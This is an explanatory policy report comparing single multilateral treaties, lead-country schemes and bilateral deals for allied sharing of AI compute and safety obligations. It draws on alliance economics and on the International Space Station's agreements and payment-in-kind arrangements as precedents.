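# Sharing AI safety obligations and compute among allied states: one agreement, one lead country, or separate deals

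## What allied states would share, and the forms an agreement can take

Allied governments have begun to share work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, such as testing new systems, and to give one another access to the computing power those systems need. States have shared expensive technology before. The United States and its partners built a space station together, a large group of countries set up a common satellite network, and European governments now buy supercomputers jointly. For AI, allies can choose between one agreement that every partner signs, a scheme run by a leading country, and a separate deal with each partner. Many partners would contribute electricity, land or staff time instead of money, so somebody has to record what those contributions are worth.

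### Computing power and its units

"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), installed by the thousand in data centres. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training takes many chips and months of work by researchers, and for today's leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars. "Frontier AI" refers to these leading models, the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time.

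The comparison also explains why allies might pool some kinds of compute and keep others at home. A training run costs the same whether one country uses the finished model or ten do, so partners save by splitting the bill, but only if they want the same model. The cost of running the model rises with use, and each country can meet its own demand with its own chips. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* therefore recommends sharing the training and leaving the rest to each member.

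The simplest unit for trading compute is the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use for one hour. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), gives $10.50 as the lowest on-demand price in May 2026 for an hour on a GB200, a recent Nvidia chip. The paper uses $10 in its calculations and notes that large buyers on long contracts usually pay less. At $10 an hour, a partner that lends 1,000 of these chips for 30 days provides 720,000 GPU-hours, worth $7.2 million.

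The problem is that chips differ in how much work they can do in an hour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the newer GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200 for serving AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps). The Russian technology site iXBT reported the estimate in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) and added two cautions. The gap in peak arithmetic speed is much smaller, and in a test with one real model the GB300 reached only about half the throughput Epoch had calculated. So 720,000 hours on the H200 might be equivalent to 90,000 hours on the GB300, or to many more, depending on the job.

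Analysts get round this by converting every chip into "H100 equivalents", based on how its performance compares with that of Nvidia's H100 processor (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100 equivalents.

### Who holds what

Most of that capacity is in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the American share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at around 75 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the European Union's at less than 5 per cent. Germany, Japan and France have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found in May 2025 that they played only marginal roles in AI clusters. The Carnegie researchers found no public record of a major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South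 Korea. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reaches a similar figure for the United States by a different method, estimating from customs records that 72 per cent of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 per cent in China.

Three-quarters of the world's compute is located in the United States, but the American government does not necessarily have it to give away. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's compute, wherever it was located, at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. Customers can use many of the clusters mapped in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) from abroad through cloud services, according to that paper.

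Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find the same split between firms and territory throughout the industry. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centres, and record which countries take part in each. Swiss companies take part in nine, but only one of those nine activities happens in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies take part in one, while four take place in Vietnam. They stress that neither having the companies nor hosting the activity gives a government control by itself. A state that promises compute to its allies must therefore buy chips, rent them, or use its laws to steer what companies do with theirs.

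The allies have much else that the United States needs. Japan and the Netherlands, along with the United States, make the most advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea and Taiwan have advanced chip factories, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Canada can offer hydroelectric power, Australia solar power, and northern Europe renewable energy and a climate that makes cooling cheap. Norway could provide capital, since its state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. The United Kingdom has a well-resourced government institute for AI security, which tests models.

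Speed may be worth more than any of these. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre with a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. They estimated that a year's delay costs an American site about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices. They put the typical time from project approval to running chips at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war in Iran), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. If they are roughly right, a partner that can connect a site to the grid a year early contributes more to a joint project than one that offers cheap power. But a fast permit has no market price, so it would be awkward to enter in an account.

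Governments can commit public supercomputers more easily than researchers. According to the essay on the OECD's site, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, and no government can promise their labour. Public supercomputers are small by commercial standards. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs, while OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 GB200 chips by December 2025.

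### The duties that go with access

States can also accept safety obligations in exchange for compute. The United States wrote such an exchange into its export law in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to give the most advanced American models, and the large chip clusters for training them, to destinations and organisations willing to accept safety and security measures. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The United States had imposed those terms alone, but allies who negotiated their own could choose among five kinds of safety obligation.

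Testing is the most familiar obligation. A state agrees to examine powerful models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, or to make its companies submit them for examination. This requires skilled staff, compute and access to the model, which not every ally has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest mutual recognition, under which one country accepts the results of a test done in another.

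A second duty is to secure chips and model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Much of this duty falls on the country that hosts the data centre, which has to ensure adequate guards, staff vetting and network security, even if a foreign company owns the model.

Reporting incidents is a lighter obligation. Governments agree to tell one another when a system causes harm, escapes its operator's control or is obtained by people who should not have it. They need a common definition of an incident, because otherwise a country that reports nothing may only be using a narrower one.

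Controlling re-export means preventing chips from reaching a country that the supplier has excluded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz reads this gap as a sign of smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The duty increasingly covers renting as well, because a customer can use a chip without taking delivery of it. *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (The Legal 500, 2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 that requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with Chinese headquarters more than a set amount of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates the threshold with about 760 H100s, a very small cluster, and estimates that China gets roughly a fifth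 of its compute by remote access. A host country that accepted this duty would have to know who is logging on to its data centres, as well as where the chips are.

Limits on training are the most far-reaching obligations. A state might promise that nobody on its territory will train a model with more than a certain amount of compute, or that such a run will start only after agreed tests. The promise would restrict almost nothing today in an allied state with no frontier developer, but in the United States it would restrict some of the largest companies. The same promise can therefore be a token contribution from one member and a very large one from another, which makes it hard to value.

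### How many agreements, and who manages

How many agreements the states sign is a separate choice from whether one party manages the scheme for the others, though discussions of such schemes often conflate the two. One country can lead under a single treaty that everyone has signed or through a series of separate deals. States can also use either form without a leader.

A bilateral agreement has two parties. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, one state is a party to every bilateral agreement in the set. If the United States signs one agreement with Japan and another with the Netherlands, Japan and the Netherlands owe each other nothing under either, and any Dutch claim to computing time is against the United States alone. In a web of bilateral deals, states sign directly with one another, and no single state is a party to every agreement.

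A multilateral agreement binds three or more parties, usually on common terms. The members may each carry out their duties separately, or they may appoint a lead party to place the orders, run the facilities and keep the accounts. They can also set up a pooled organisation, a joint body that owns or manages the shared assets and answers to its members. A lead party has its own government and interests, and the other members depend on the agreement to restrain it, whereas members of a pooled organisation have a formal share in running it.

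Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four strategies to middle powers, the states below the United States and China that still have substantial economic or technical resources. They can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Alignment leads most naturally to joining an arrangement led by one country. Sharing sovereignty calls for a multilateral agreement and perhaps a pooled organisation, while a hedging state would want bilateral deals with more than one supplier.

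The main cases sort as follows.

| Case | Agreements | Who manages | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | One treaty, plus separate deals with NASA | NASA leads | Multilateral with a lead party, combined with hub-and-spoke |
| Intelsat (satellites) | Common agreements among all members | An American company at first, later the organisation itself | Multilateral with a lead party, then a pooled organisation |
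| EuroHPC (supercomputers) | One common legal basis | A joint European body | Pooled organisation |
| US chip deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia | A separate deal with each | No joint manager; the United States controls chip exports | Hub-and-spoke |
| Pax Silica (AI supply chains) | A common declaration, plus bilateral deals | The United States leads | Hub-and-spoke under a common declaration |
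| AI safety institutes | Bilateral deals between some pairs, plus a common network | Each institute runs its own work | Partial web, combined with a multilateral network |

Half of the rows combine two forms, and Intelsat moved from one form to another. Countries have practical reasons to mix forms. Incident reports are most useful when every member files them in the same format, which favours a common text. The terms on which a country receives chips, however, may depend on its security record and what it can offer in return. Ten allies could therefore sign one agreement on reporting and leave chip supply to separate deals with the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect bilateral deals, small groups and broader coalitions to exist side by side, depending on the issue.

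If ten states cooperate through a hub, the hub signs a separate agreement with each of the other nine, making 9 agreements. A full web, in which every pair of states signs its own agreement, takes 45. In general, *n* states need *n* − 1 agreements with a hub and *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in a full web. A multilateral scheme needs 1, though agreeing on its text may be slow. The space station's pattern, a common treaty plus a separate deal between the hub and each partner, would take 10. When an eleventh state joins, the hub signs one more agreement and the full web grows by ten, while in a multilateral scheme the newcomer only has to accede to the existing text on its terms for new members.

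## Why the number of agreements matters

A state that leads a scheme usually has to give its partners something in return for accepting a safety obligation, and the number of agreements affects how much it has to give. Thompson and Verdier (2014), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, built a mathematical model in which a founding state wants others to join an arrangement and compensates them for complying. The founder can offer every state the same terms in one agreement or negotiate with each separately.

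Separate deals multiply transaction costs, which include drafting, negotiating and monitoring each agreement and settling disputes. A single agreement saves much of that work, but the founder has to give every member as much as it takes to win over the most reluctant one. Members that would have joined for less keep the difference, which Thompson and Verdier call the "member surplus".

### Common terms and tailored terms

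Suppose a lead country wants five partners to adopt the same safeguard in their data centres, and they need compensation of 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 units to accept it. A uniform offer has to be 10, or the fifth partner will stay out. The lead country then pays 50, plus the cost of one joint negotiation, *T*. If it knows what each partner needs, it can pay exactly that in five separate deals, for a total of 25 plus five times the cost of a two-party negotiation, *t*. Separate deals are cheaper when 5*t* is less than 25 + *T*.

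If one unit is $10 million worth of computing time, the lead country saves $250 million in compensation. Diplomats' salaries would never cost that much, but delay might, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay at one American data centre costs $550 million. A single agreement could be delayed if the group is slow to agree on a text, and five separate deals could also take years if the same officials have to negotiate them all.

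The lead country can also combine the two forms. It could offer 4 units in a common agreement, which three partners would accept, and sign separate deals with the other two. Thompson and Verdier assume for simplicity that every negotiation costs the same, however many states take part. If that cost is 3 units, the combination is the cheapest way to include all five partners.

| Arrangement | Compensation | Negotiations | Total cost |
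|---|---|---|---|
| One agreement on uniform terms | 50 | 1 | 53 |
| Five separate deals | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| Common agreement with three partners, separate deals with two | 28 | 3 | 37 |
| Five separate deals with a best-terms clause | 50 | 5 | 65 |
| Five separate deals, with every partner claiming to need 10 | 50 | 5 | 65 |

A best-terms clause, known in trade as a most-favoured-nation clause, entitles each partner to anything better that another partner obtains. Once the fifth partner gets 10, the other four get 10 as well, so the lead country has negotiated five times and owes the same total compensation as under a uniform offer. However, Thompson and Verdier point out that such clauses made countries more willing to negotiate bilateral trade concessions, because they knew that a later, more generous deal with someone else would not undercut theirs. A best-terms clause may therefore make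 each negotiation easier while raising the total compensation.

Partners can also undermine tailored terms by exaggerating what they need. The partner that needs 2 units gains 8 if it convinces the lead country that it needs 10. Thompson and Verdier conclude that a founder who cannot check such claims should make one uniform offer and let states decide whether to join. A lead country could check some of the costs of an AI safeguard, such as guards and equipment, but would have more trouble checking a government's claim that parliament will never accept the rule.

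Uniform terms also make it expensive to include the most reluctant partner. The lead country could win over the first four partners with a uniform offer of 6, or 24 in total. Including the fifth would raise the offer to 10 for everyone and add 26 to the total, of which 16 would go to partners that would have accepted 6. A separate deal with the fifth partner would cost 10 plus the cost of negotiating it. A lead country limited to uniform terms therefore has a reason to leave that partner out, or to weaken the safeguard until it costs less to adopt. For this reason, Thompson and Verdier expect the common part of an arrangement to be shallow, with separate deals adding the more demanding obligations.

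They compare the model with four areas of international law. States have signed more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties, mostly from standard templates that simplify negotiation, and the affected companies notice violations themselves. Human rights law uses multilateral treaties. Trade law combines a common agreement with bilateral deals. On climate change, the Kyoto Protocol set different targets for different countries within one treaty. Japan, Canada and Russia ratified it after winning permission to count more of the carbon that their forests and land absorb.

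These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Thompson and Verdier themselves chose the four areas and rated the costs in each as high or low. But they show that states can tailor terms inside a single treaty as well as through separate deals, such as the American chip deals with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Tailoring inside a treaty lets weaker states negotiate as a group, while separate deals let the founder keep its concessions more private.

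### The bargaining power of a hub

Separate deals save the lead country 25 units that its partners would otherwise receive. A powerful state may also want separate deals for the control they give it. *Powerplay* (Cha 2009) argues that this is why the United States built a hub-and-spoke system of separate alliances in East Asia after the Second World War, while preferring a multilateral alliance in Europe. Washington wanted anti-communist allies in South Korea and Taiwan, but it feared that their leaders, Syngman Rhee and Chiang Kai-shek, would start wars and draw the United States into them.

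In a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, *Powerplay*, Cha described how the United States made each ally dependent on its aid and then adjusted the aid when the ally threatened to act on its own. President Eisenhower, for example, would not approve a shipment of planes to Chiang until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas in Burma. In a multilateral alliance, other members could have had a say in such decisions. A state that supplies computing power could do much the same by slowing chip deliveries or restricting access to its cloud services.

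In *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System in East Asia*, Izumikawa (2020) disputes Cha's account of what Washington wanted. He cites National Security Council documents showing that the Eisenhower administration still sought a multilateral alliance after signing the bilateral ones, and he criticizes Cha for relying on pre-1953 documents. He argues that the allies mattered at least as much. They wanted direct ties with the United States because it could offer far more security than they could offer one another. Cha also reports that Australia, New Zealand and Japan turned down an American proposal for a Pacific grouping. The later documents count against the idea that the United States set out to keep its allies apart, but they are compatible with Cha's evidence that it used the bilateral ties as leverage once it had them.

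Izumikawa also found that the stronger an ally's tie with the United States became, the less reason it had to build ties with other allies. Proposals to begin with bilateral AI deals and widen them later could face the same problem, because a partner that already gets its chips from Washington may see little benefit in a wider agreement. Cha notes that groups of three and four countries did grow out of the Asian alliances, for purposes such as disaster relief, but only after the Cold War.

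### Free riding among allies

Small NATO allies had the advantage of being protected by larger allies' armies. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains this by treating deterrence as a collective good. A good is collective if nobody can exclude those who do not pay for it, or if an extra user costs the others little or nothing. An army that deters an attack on Germany also protects Belgium at almost no extra cost, so Belgium has less reason to pay for its own army.

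The same thing could happen with AI testing. Suppose a test of a new model costs $6 million and all allies can use the results. A large country would gain $8 million and a country half its size would gain $4 million, following the rule of thumb in Zeckhauser (2015) that a player twice as big benefits twice as much. The large country will pay for the test by itself, and the small one can use the results for free. A further test might be worth $5 million to the large country and $2.5 million to the small one. Together they would gain $7.5 million for $6 million, but neither will buy it alone. The large country therefore pays more than its share, and the alliance still does too little testing.

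Olson and Zeckhauser checked the prediction against the defence budgets of 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5 per cent, Denmark 3.3 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of national product it spent on defence was 0.49, a moderate relationship. Portugal spent 7.7 per cent despite having one of the smallest economies. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser expect countries to contribute more when their forces also serve their own purposes.

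They propose that countries share the cost of each additional unit in proportion to their benefits from it. If the large country pays $4 million for the further test and the small one pays $2 million, both gain. NATO already divided the cost of common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and for these the pattern reversed, with larger members spending a smaller share of their income than smaller members did. Cost sharing is probably not the whole reason, because the facilities were all in continental Europe and the host countries eventually came to own them.

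Olson and Zeckhauser also doubt that a large ally can correct the imbalance with threats. It values the common defence more than any other member does, so it would be hurt most if it carried out a threat to stop contributing. Eisenhower could pressure Chiang because he could withhold planes from Taiwan and still defend it, whereas NATO could hardly deter an attack on Germany while leaving Belgium exposed.

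### Compute and safety as different goods

A GPU-hour is more like a shipment of planes than like deterrence, because only one user can have a given hour on a chip and the owner can refuse access. A supplier can therefore set a different price and different conditions for each partner. A trained model is an intermediate case, because many countries can use copies of the same weights at once, but whoever holds the weights can decline to share them.

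Safety work often benefits countries that did not pay for it. If testers find that a model can help with cyberattacks and the developer fixes the problem, every potential target is safer. The resulting temptation to free-ride is one reason useful safety measures go unadopted, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that AI scientists meeting in Venice called for AI safety to be recognized as a "global public good". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use experience with climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether that framework helps in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025).

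AI safety obligations work in different ways. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, classified public goods by how individual contributions combine. Usually they add up, as incident reports would, since each one gives the other members more information. In a "best-shot" case, only the largest contribution counts. Testing can come close to this, because one thorough examination of a model may serve everyone. In a "weakest-link" case, the smallest contribution sets the level for all.

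When several countries hold copies of a model's weights, security is a weakest-link good, meaning the weights are only as safe as the least protected copy. If four hosts have a security level of 9 and the fifth has a level of 3, a thief will target the fifth, and raising one of the others to 10 achieves nothing. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and their experiments supported this. Governments may behave differently, especially if one of them would suffer little from a theft or cannot afford better protection. The other members would then gain by paying for its security or by keeping the weights out of its data centres.

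For limits on training, the most advanced developer may matter more than the least careful one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms and measures danger by how far the leader's capabilities exceed a safety threshold. On that view, the agreement has to include the countries with leading developers, and adding other countries reduces the risk much less.

Whether risks add up also affects what kind of agreement would work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a game in which two players each decide whether to start AI systems improving themselves. If each player who goes ahead adds to the danger, a moderate level of risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if neither went ahead but each gains by going ahead. If a second player adds no further danger, a high level of risk produces a stag hunt, in which each is content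 to hold back as long as the other does. An agreement would need penalties in the prisoner's dilemma, but inspections that reassure both sides might be enough in the stag hunt.

### Separate compute deals with common safety rules

These differences give some support to combining bilateral deals on compute with multilateral rules on safety. Partners have different things to offer in exchange for chips, from hydroelectric power to chip-making equipment, so uniform terms would give some of them more chips than their contributions justify. Test results and incident reports are useful to all partners, and a common format saves each pair of states from negotiating its own.

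Thompson and Verdier reject the idea that the type of good determines the form of agreement. Trade and human rights treaties have wide membership without supplying public goods, and negotiators can turn a public good into something states can own and withhold, as they did with tradable emissions permits. In their model, separate terms become more attractive when compliance costs vary widely and each state's conduct has large effects on the others. Limits on AI training fit that description because they would cost the United States far more than most of its allies. The model therefore suggests modest common rules, such as for incident reporting, with additional terms for the states with the highest compliance costs.

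Compute deals cannot be entirely separate either. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* contrasts trade, which has a multilateral agreement, with double taxation, for which states have signed around 2,000 bilateral treaties. Thompson and Verdier cite Rixen, who argues that bilateral bargaining handles the division of gains better as long as the deals do not affect outsiders. Chip deals can affect outsiders strongly. If a supplier accepts weak re-export controls from one partner, the chips may reach a country that all the other partners want to exclude. Deals could set different quantities and prices, but they would need common minimum standards for re-export and data-centre security.

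The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons are a precedent for such a mixture. They combine a multilateral treaty with bilateral security guarantees, mostly from the United States. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats bilateral diplomacy as an efficient part of that system, in which the superpowers use both threats and bribes. The nuclear case therefore supports combining the two forms, but not separating the benefits from the duties.

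### The case for tying access to compliance

If allies negotiate compute and safety separately, they may remove the main reason to comply with the safety rules. Most human rights treaties have more than 100 parties, but governments find it hard to punish violations because they have no direct benefit to withdraw in return. A safety agreement with no connection to compute could likewise attract many signatures and change little. Thompson and Verdier assume that states that sign will comply, so their model can't show whether this would happen.

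*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models compliance with an agreement between two rival blocs. The model implies that the agreement is more stable when breaking it adds little to a bloc's chance of winning the AI race, and when keeping it greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Among allies, a compute supplier could reduce the gain from cheating by cutting off a partner that cheats, though this would work better for cloud access and future deliveries than for chips the partner has already installed.

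Tying compute access to safety obligations would also increase the supplier's power. If the supplier alone judges compliance, it can suspend access over an unrelated dispute and claim there was a safety breach. The arrangement would also do little to restrain the supplier. The largest frontier developers are American, but no ally can switch off the compute located in the United States. Japan and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, but under separate deals each would have to make that threat alone.

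Members could reduce these problems by using the common agreement to define what counts as a breach and having a joint body decide whether one has occurred. Each compute deal could then allow suspension only after that body finds a breach. The United States would have to give up some of the control that Cha describes, and its partners would need to offer enough in return to make that worthwhile.

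## The International Space Station: one treaty, separate deals with NASA, and payment in kind

The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit that the United States built with Canada, Japan, Russia and eleven European countries. One treaty binds all of them, and each partner also has its own agreement with NASA. The space agencies try to pay one another with equipment and services instead of money, so they have had to work out what to do when a partner changes an order, delivers late or cancels a project. Allies who exchanged electricity, land or staff time for compute would face the same problems.

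### Three levels of agreement

President Reagan invited allied countries to join the project in 1984. When talks on the legal terms began in 1986, the United States negotiated a separate agreement with each government. Whenever one partner obtained a change, American negotiators had to visit the other capitals in turn to get it accepted, and any further change meant more visits (Ferrazzani and Farand, 2014, *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*). The other governments found this impractical, and at the end of 1987 the United States agreed to negotiate a single text with all of them together. Ferrazzani and Farand, both of the European Space Agency (ESA), suggest that a leading country may prefer separate talks because they are easier to control. The United States gave up some of that control over the treaty but kept separate agreements between the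 agencies.

The partners have three levels of agreement. The top level is the intergovernmental agreement of January 1998, whose English text the Dutch government published in *Verdrag tussen Canada, Lidstaten van het Europees Ruimte-Agentschap, Japan, de Russische Federatie* (1998). It replaced a 1988 agreement that did not include Russia. It covers matters that a space agency cannot settle by itself, such as which country's law applies in each module, and commits the governments to waive most damage claims against one another. The eleven European governments count as one partner and act through ESA.

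The level below the treaty consists of four memoranda of understanding, which NASA signed with ESA, the Japanese government, the Canadian Space Agency and the Russian Space Agency (RSA, now Roscosmos). They set out the detailed rights and duties in mostly similar terms and differ mainly in the equipment each partner supplies. The lowest level consists of implementing arrangements, in which NASA and a partner settle the terms of particular exchanges. Each level must comply with the one above it.

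NASA is the only agency that is a party to all four memoranda, so the other agencies owe obligations to one another through NASA rather than directly. The treaty stops NASA from using this position to trade away one partner's rights in a deal with another. For example, NASA and ESA cannot amend a clause that records Japan's rights without Japan's written consent.

The negotiators also agreed in December 1996 that NASA must be a party to every implementing arrangement, so that it could keep the agencies' obligations consistent. Partners can still make deals without NASA, but only outside the three-level structure. For example, ESA gave Japan a laboratory freezer in return for twelve equipment racks. Ferrazzani and Farand consider it unclear how far the station's common rules apply to such deals. Unlike the Asian allies in Izumikawa's study, the partners traded directly with one another, probably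 because each space agency made equipment the others needed.

Admitting Russia took far longer than the partners had hoped. The 1988 treaty had no clause for adding partners. The governments agreed to make only essential changes, but they needed fifteen rounds of talks between April 1994 and December 1996 and ended up replacing the whole text. Meanwhile, NASA revised its three existing memoranda and negotiated a fourth with Russia, which took more than ten rounds. New members can join a single treaty easily only if its drafters plan for them from the start.

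Ratification took even longer. The 1998 treaty entered into force for Europe in early 2007, and the memorandum between NASA and ESA in January 2008. Until then, Europe participated almost entirely under a one-page arrangement in which governments agreed to apply the treaty as far as their domestic law allowed. For constitutional reasons, some European states could not sign even this arrangement. Allies sharing compute would probably need a similar stopgap, because the chips they promised one another could be obsolete by the time every parliament approved their treaty.

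### What NASA decides as lead party

The treaty gives the United States the lead role in managing and coordinating the station. Through NASA, the United States is responsible for making the parts work together, setting overall safety requirements and planning operations. Each other partner manages its own programme and decides alone on design questions that affect only its own hardware, unless the jointly agreed documents already cover them.

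The partners had to bargain for this independence. The United States at first wanted legal jurisdiction over the entire station, and each partner obtained jurisdiction over its own modules only after months of discussion. The Europeans also proposed the principle of a "genuine partnership", which became part of the treaty. NASA had managed all of Spacelab, an earlier laboratory that ESA built for the Space Shuttle, and had imposed changes that left ESA unable to control its schedule and costs.

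NASA and ESA's *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed on the same day as the treaty, gives a board chaired by NASA control of the station's requirements and layout during design and assembly. ESA can appeal the chair's decision to a committee that the two agencies co-chair. During the appeal, ESA does not have to apply the decision to its own hardware, but NASA may go ahead with its part.

A Multilateral Coordination Board, with a member from each of the five agencies, coordinates operations. It is supposed to decide by consensus, but if the members cannot agree in time, the NASA chair can decide. A partner that objects can ask for formal consultations and, while they continue, refuse to apply the decision to its own equipment. The chair cannot settle political questions, or others that are not mainly technical, alone, and the board cannot take away rights that a memorandum grants. In an orbital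 emergency for which the partners have no agreed procedure, NASA decides if there is no time to reach consensus. The memorandum between NASA and RSA contains the same rules on deadlock.

A partner can choose who uses its share of the station, but it needs the consensus of all the partners before it lets an outside government or company use a module. A compute agreement could apply the same rule to re-export, so that no member could give an outsider access to shared chips without the others' consent.

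NASA works with the partners to set overall safety requirements for the station. Each partner then writes detailed rules for its own hardware and certifies that the hardware meets them. These rules must be at least as strict as the overall requirements. NASA certifies the station as a whole. A common minimum makes sense because the crew's safety depends largely on the least safe part of the station. A fire in one module could endanger everyone aboard. Allies that held copies of the same model weights could use a similar procedure, with each host certifying its own data centres against a common standard and the lead party reviewing the whole system.

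Ferrazzani and Farand report that the partners made decisions in an orderly way "without a trace of dispute". They watched the negotiations from within ESA, so they are well informed but not neutral. They also acknowledge that the lead role lets the United States impose technical specifications, and the costs of meeting them, on its partners. The lack of disputes may therefore partly reflect the partners' dependence on NASA as well as the quality of the rules.

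### How the partners divide use and costs

NASA and Canada supply much of the equipment that keeps the station working, such as solar panels and a robotic arm. Europe and Japan supply laboratories that depend on this equipment. Europe gives up almost half of the experiment space in its laboratory, Columbus, in exchange for power and other services. The table gives the shares outside the Russian part of the station, as NASA and ESA recorded them in 1998. The partners divide only the power and crew time left over after the station's own needs have been met.

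| Partner | Power and crew time | Experiment space in Columbus | Common operating costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% | 46.7% | 76.6% |
| Japan | 12.8% | None | 12.8% |
| Europe | 8.3% | 51% | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Each partner's share of the common operating costs equals its share of power and crew time. These costs include running the control centres and delivering food, water and crew. If they came to $1 billion in a year, ESA, with its 8.3% share, would owe $83 million in goods or services. The arrangement resembles Olson and Zeckhauser's proposal that allies divide costs in proportion to their benefits. Each partner pays separately for its own modules and experiments, and none can charge the others for the cost of developing its hardware.

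ESA can meet its share by doing work that NASA accepts after consulting the other partners. Cargo flights count, as do staff ESA sends to help run the station. Any debt this work does not cover stays with ESA and does not pass to another partner. The partners report their actual and expected costs to a joint panel each year, and the Multilateral Coordination Board approves a ceiling. If a partner fails to pay, the others meet to discuss it and may reduce that partner's rights to use the station. There is no automatic penalty, and every partner's obligations depend on its government providing the funds.

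Russia's terms are different. It keeps full use of its own modules and the power it generates, and it bears the common costs of supporting its own part of the station. When the crew had only three members, NASA and RSA were each entitled to half of the crew time left for research. NASA also took responsibility for the standard launch of Canada's hardware, whereas Europe and Japan had to repay NASA for launching their laboratories. The treaty limits such differences to some extent. A partner that provides launches for repayment must offer them to the other partners on the same basis in comparable circumstances, much as a best-terms clause would require.

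The agencies fixed the percentages long before they agreed on all the payments. In 2005, NASA had cost-sharing arrangements with Canada and Russia but had not yet signed any with ESA or Japan (Bartoe, 2005, *Second-Tier Agreements in the International Space Station (ISS) Program*). ESA still had time, because its share of the costs would begin only once Columbus was attached to the station and working. In 2007, NASA and ESA agreed in principle that ESA would cover its share of the common costs and the transport of its own supplies by providing five flights of its Automated Transfer Vehicle, an uncrewed craft that carried about six tonnes of cargo. Three years later, they had still not signed a formal arrangement (Veldhuyzen, 2010, *The International Space Station as a "Trading Post in Outer Space"*).

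### The exchange for the launch of Columbus

The launch of Columbus was a separate debt, which ESA also wanted to settle without sending money to NASA. ESA distinguishes barter, in which each side receives something it would otherwise have had to provide for itself, from ordinary contributions in kind. In October 1997 ESA agreed to supply two connecting modules, Nodes 2 and 3, along with freezers, refrigerators, spare parts and engineering support. In return, the Space Shuttle would carry Columbus into orbit.

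NASA then asked ESA to redesign the nodes to include functions it had planned to put in an American living module. In an August 2000 amendment, NASA took over from ESA the purchase of some American equipment for Node 3. This did not fully make up for the extra work, but ESA accepted the shortfall because the equipment seemed likely to cost much more than NASA had estimated. ESA and the Italian Space Agency, which handled the work on the nodes, agreed to increase the project's budget.

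A second exchange had meanwhile become unbalanced in the other direction. ESA had offered NASA two cupolas, small modules with windows from which the crew can watch the robotic arm. In return, the Shuttle would carry five European payloads for the outside of the station, and Columbus could carry an extra 68 kilograms at launch. NASA cancelled the second cupola in September 1999, before the agencies had signed the agreement. The agencies kept NASA's side of the deal unchanged, so ESA owed NASA for the cupola it no longer had to build, and they decided to settle the difference elsewhere.

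By 2002 NASA had ordered further changes to the nodes, and in July of that year the agencies settled both problems together. Much of ESA's compensation came from work it no longer had to do. Instead of the nine refrigerator units and a spare it had promised for the station, it had to deliver only one test unit. NASA also gave ESA storage equipment and a fixed credit towards astronaut training, and dropped its claim over the cancelled cupola. ESA agreed to make some changes to the remaining cupola.

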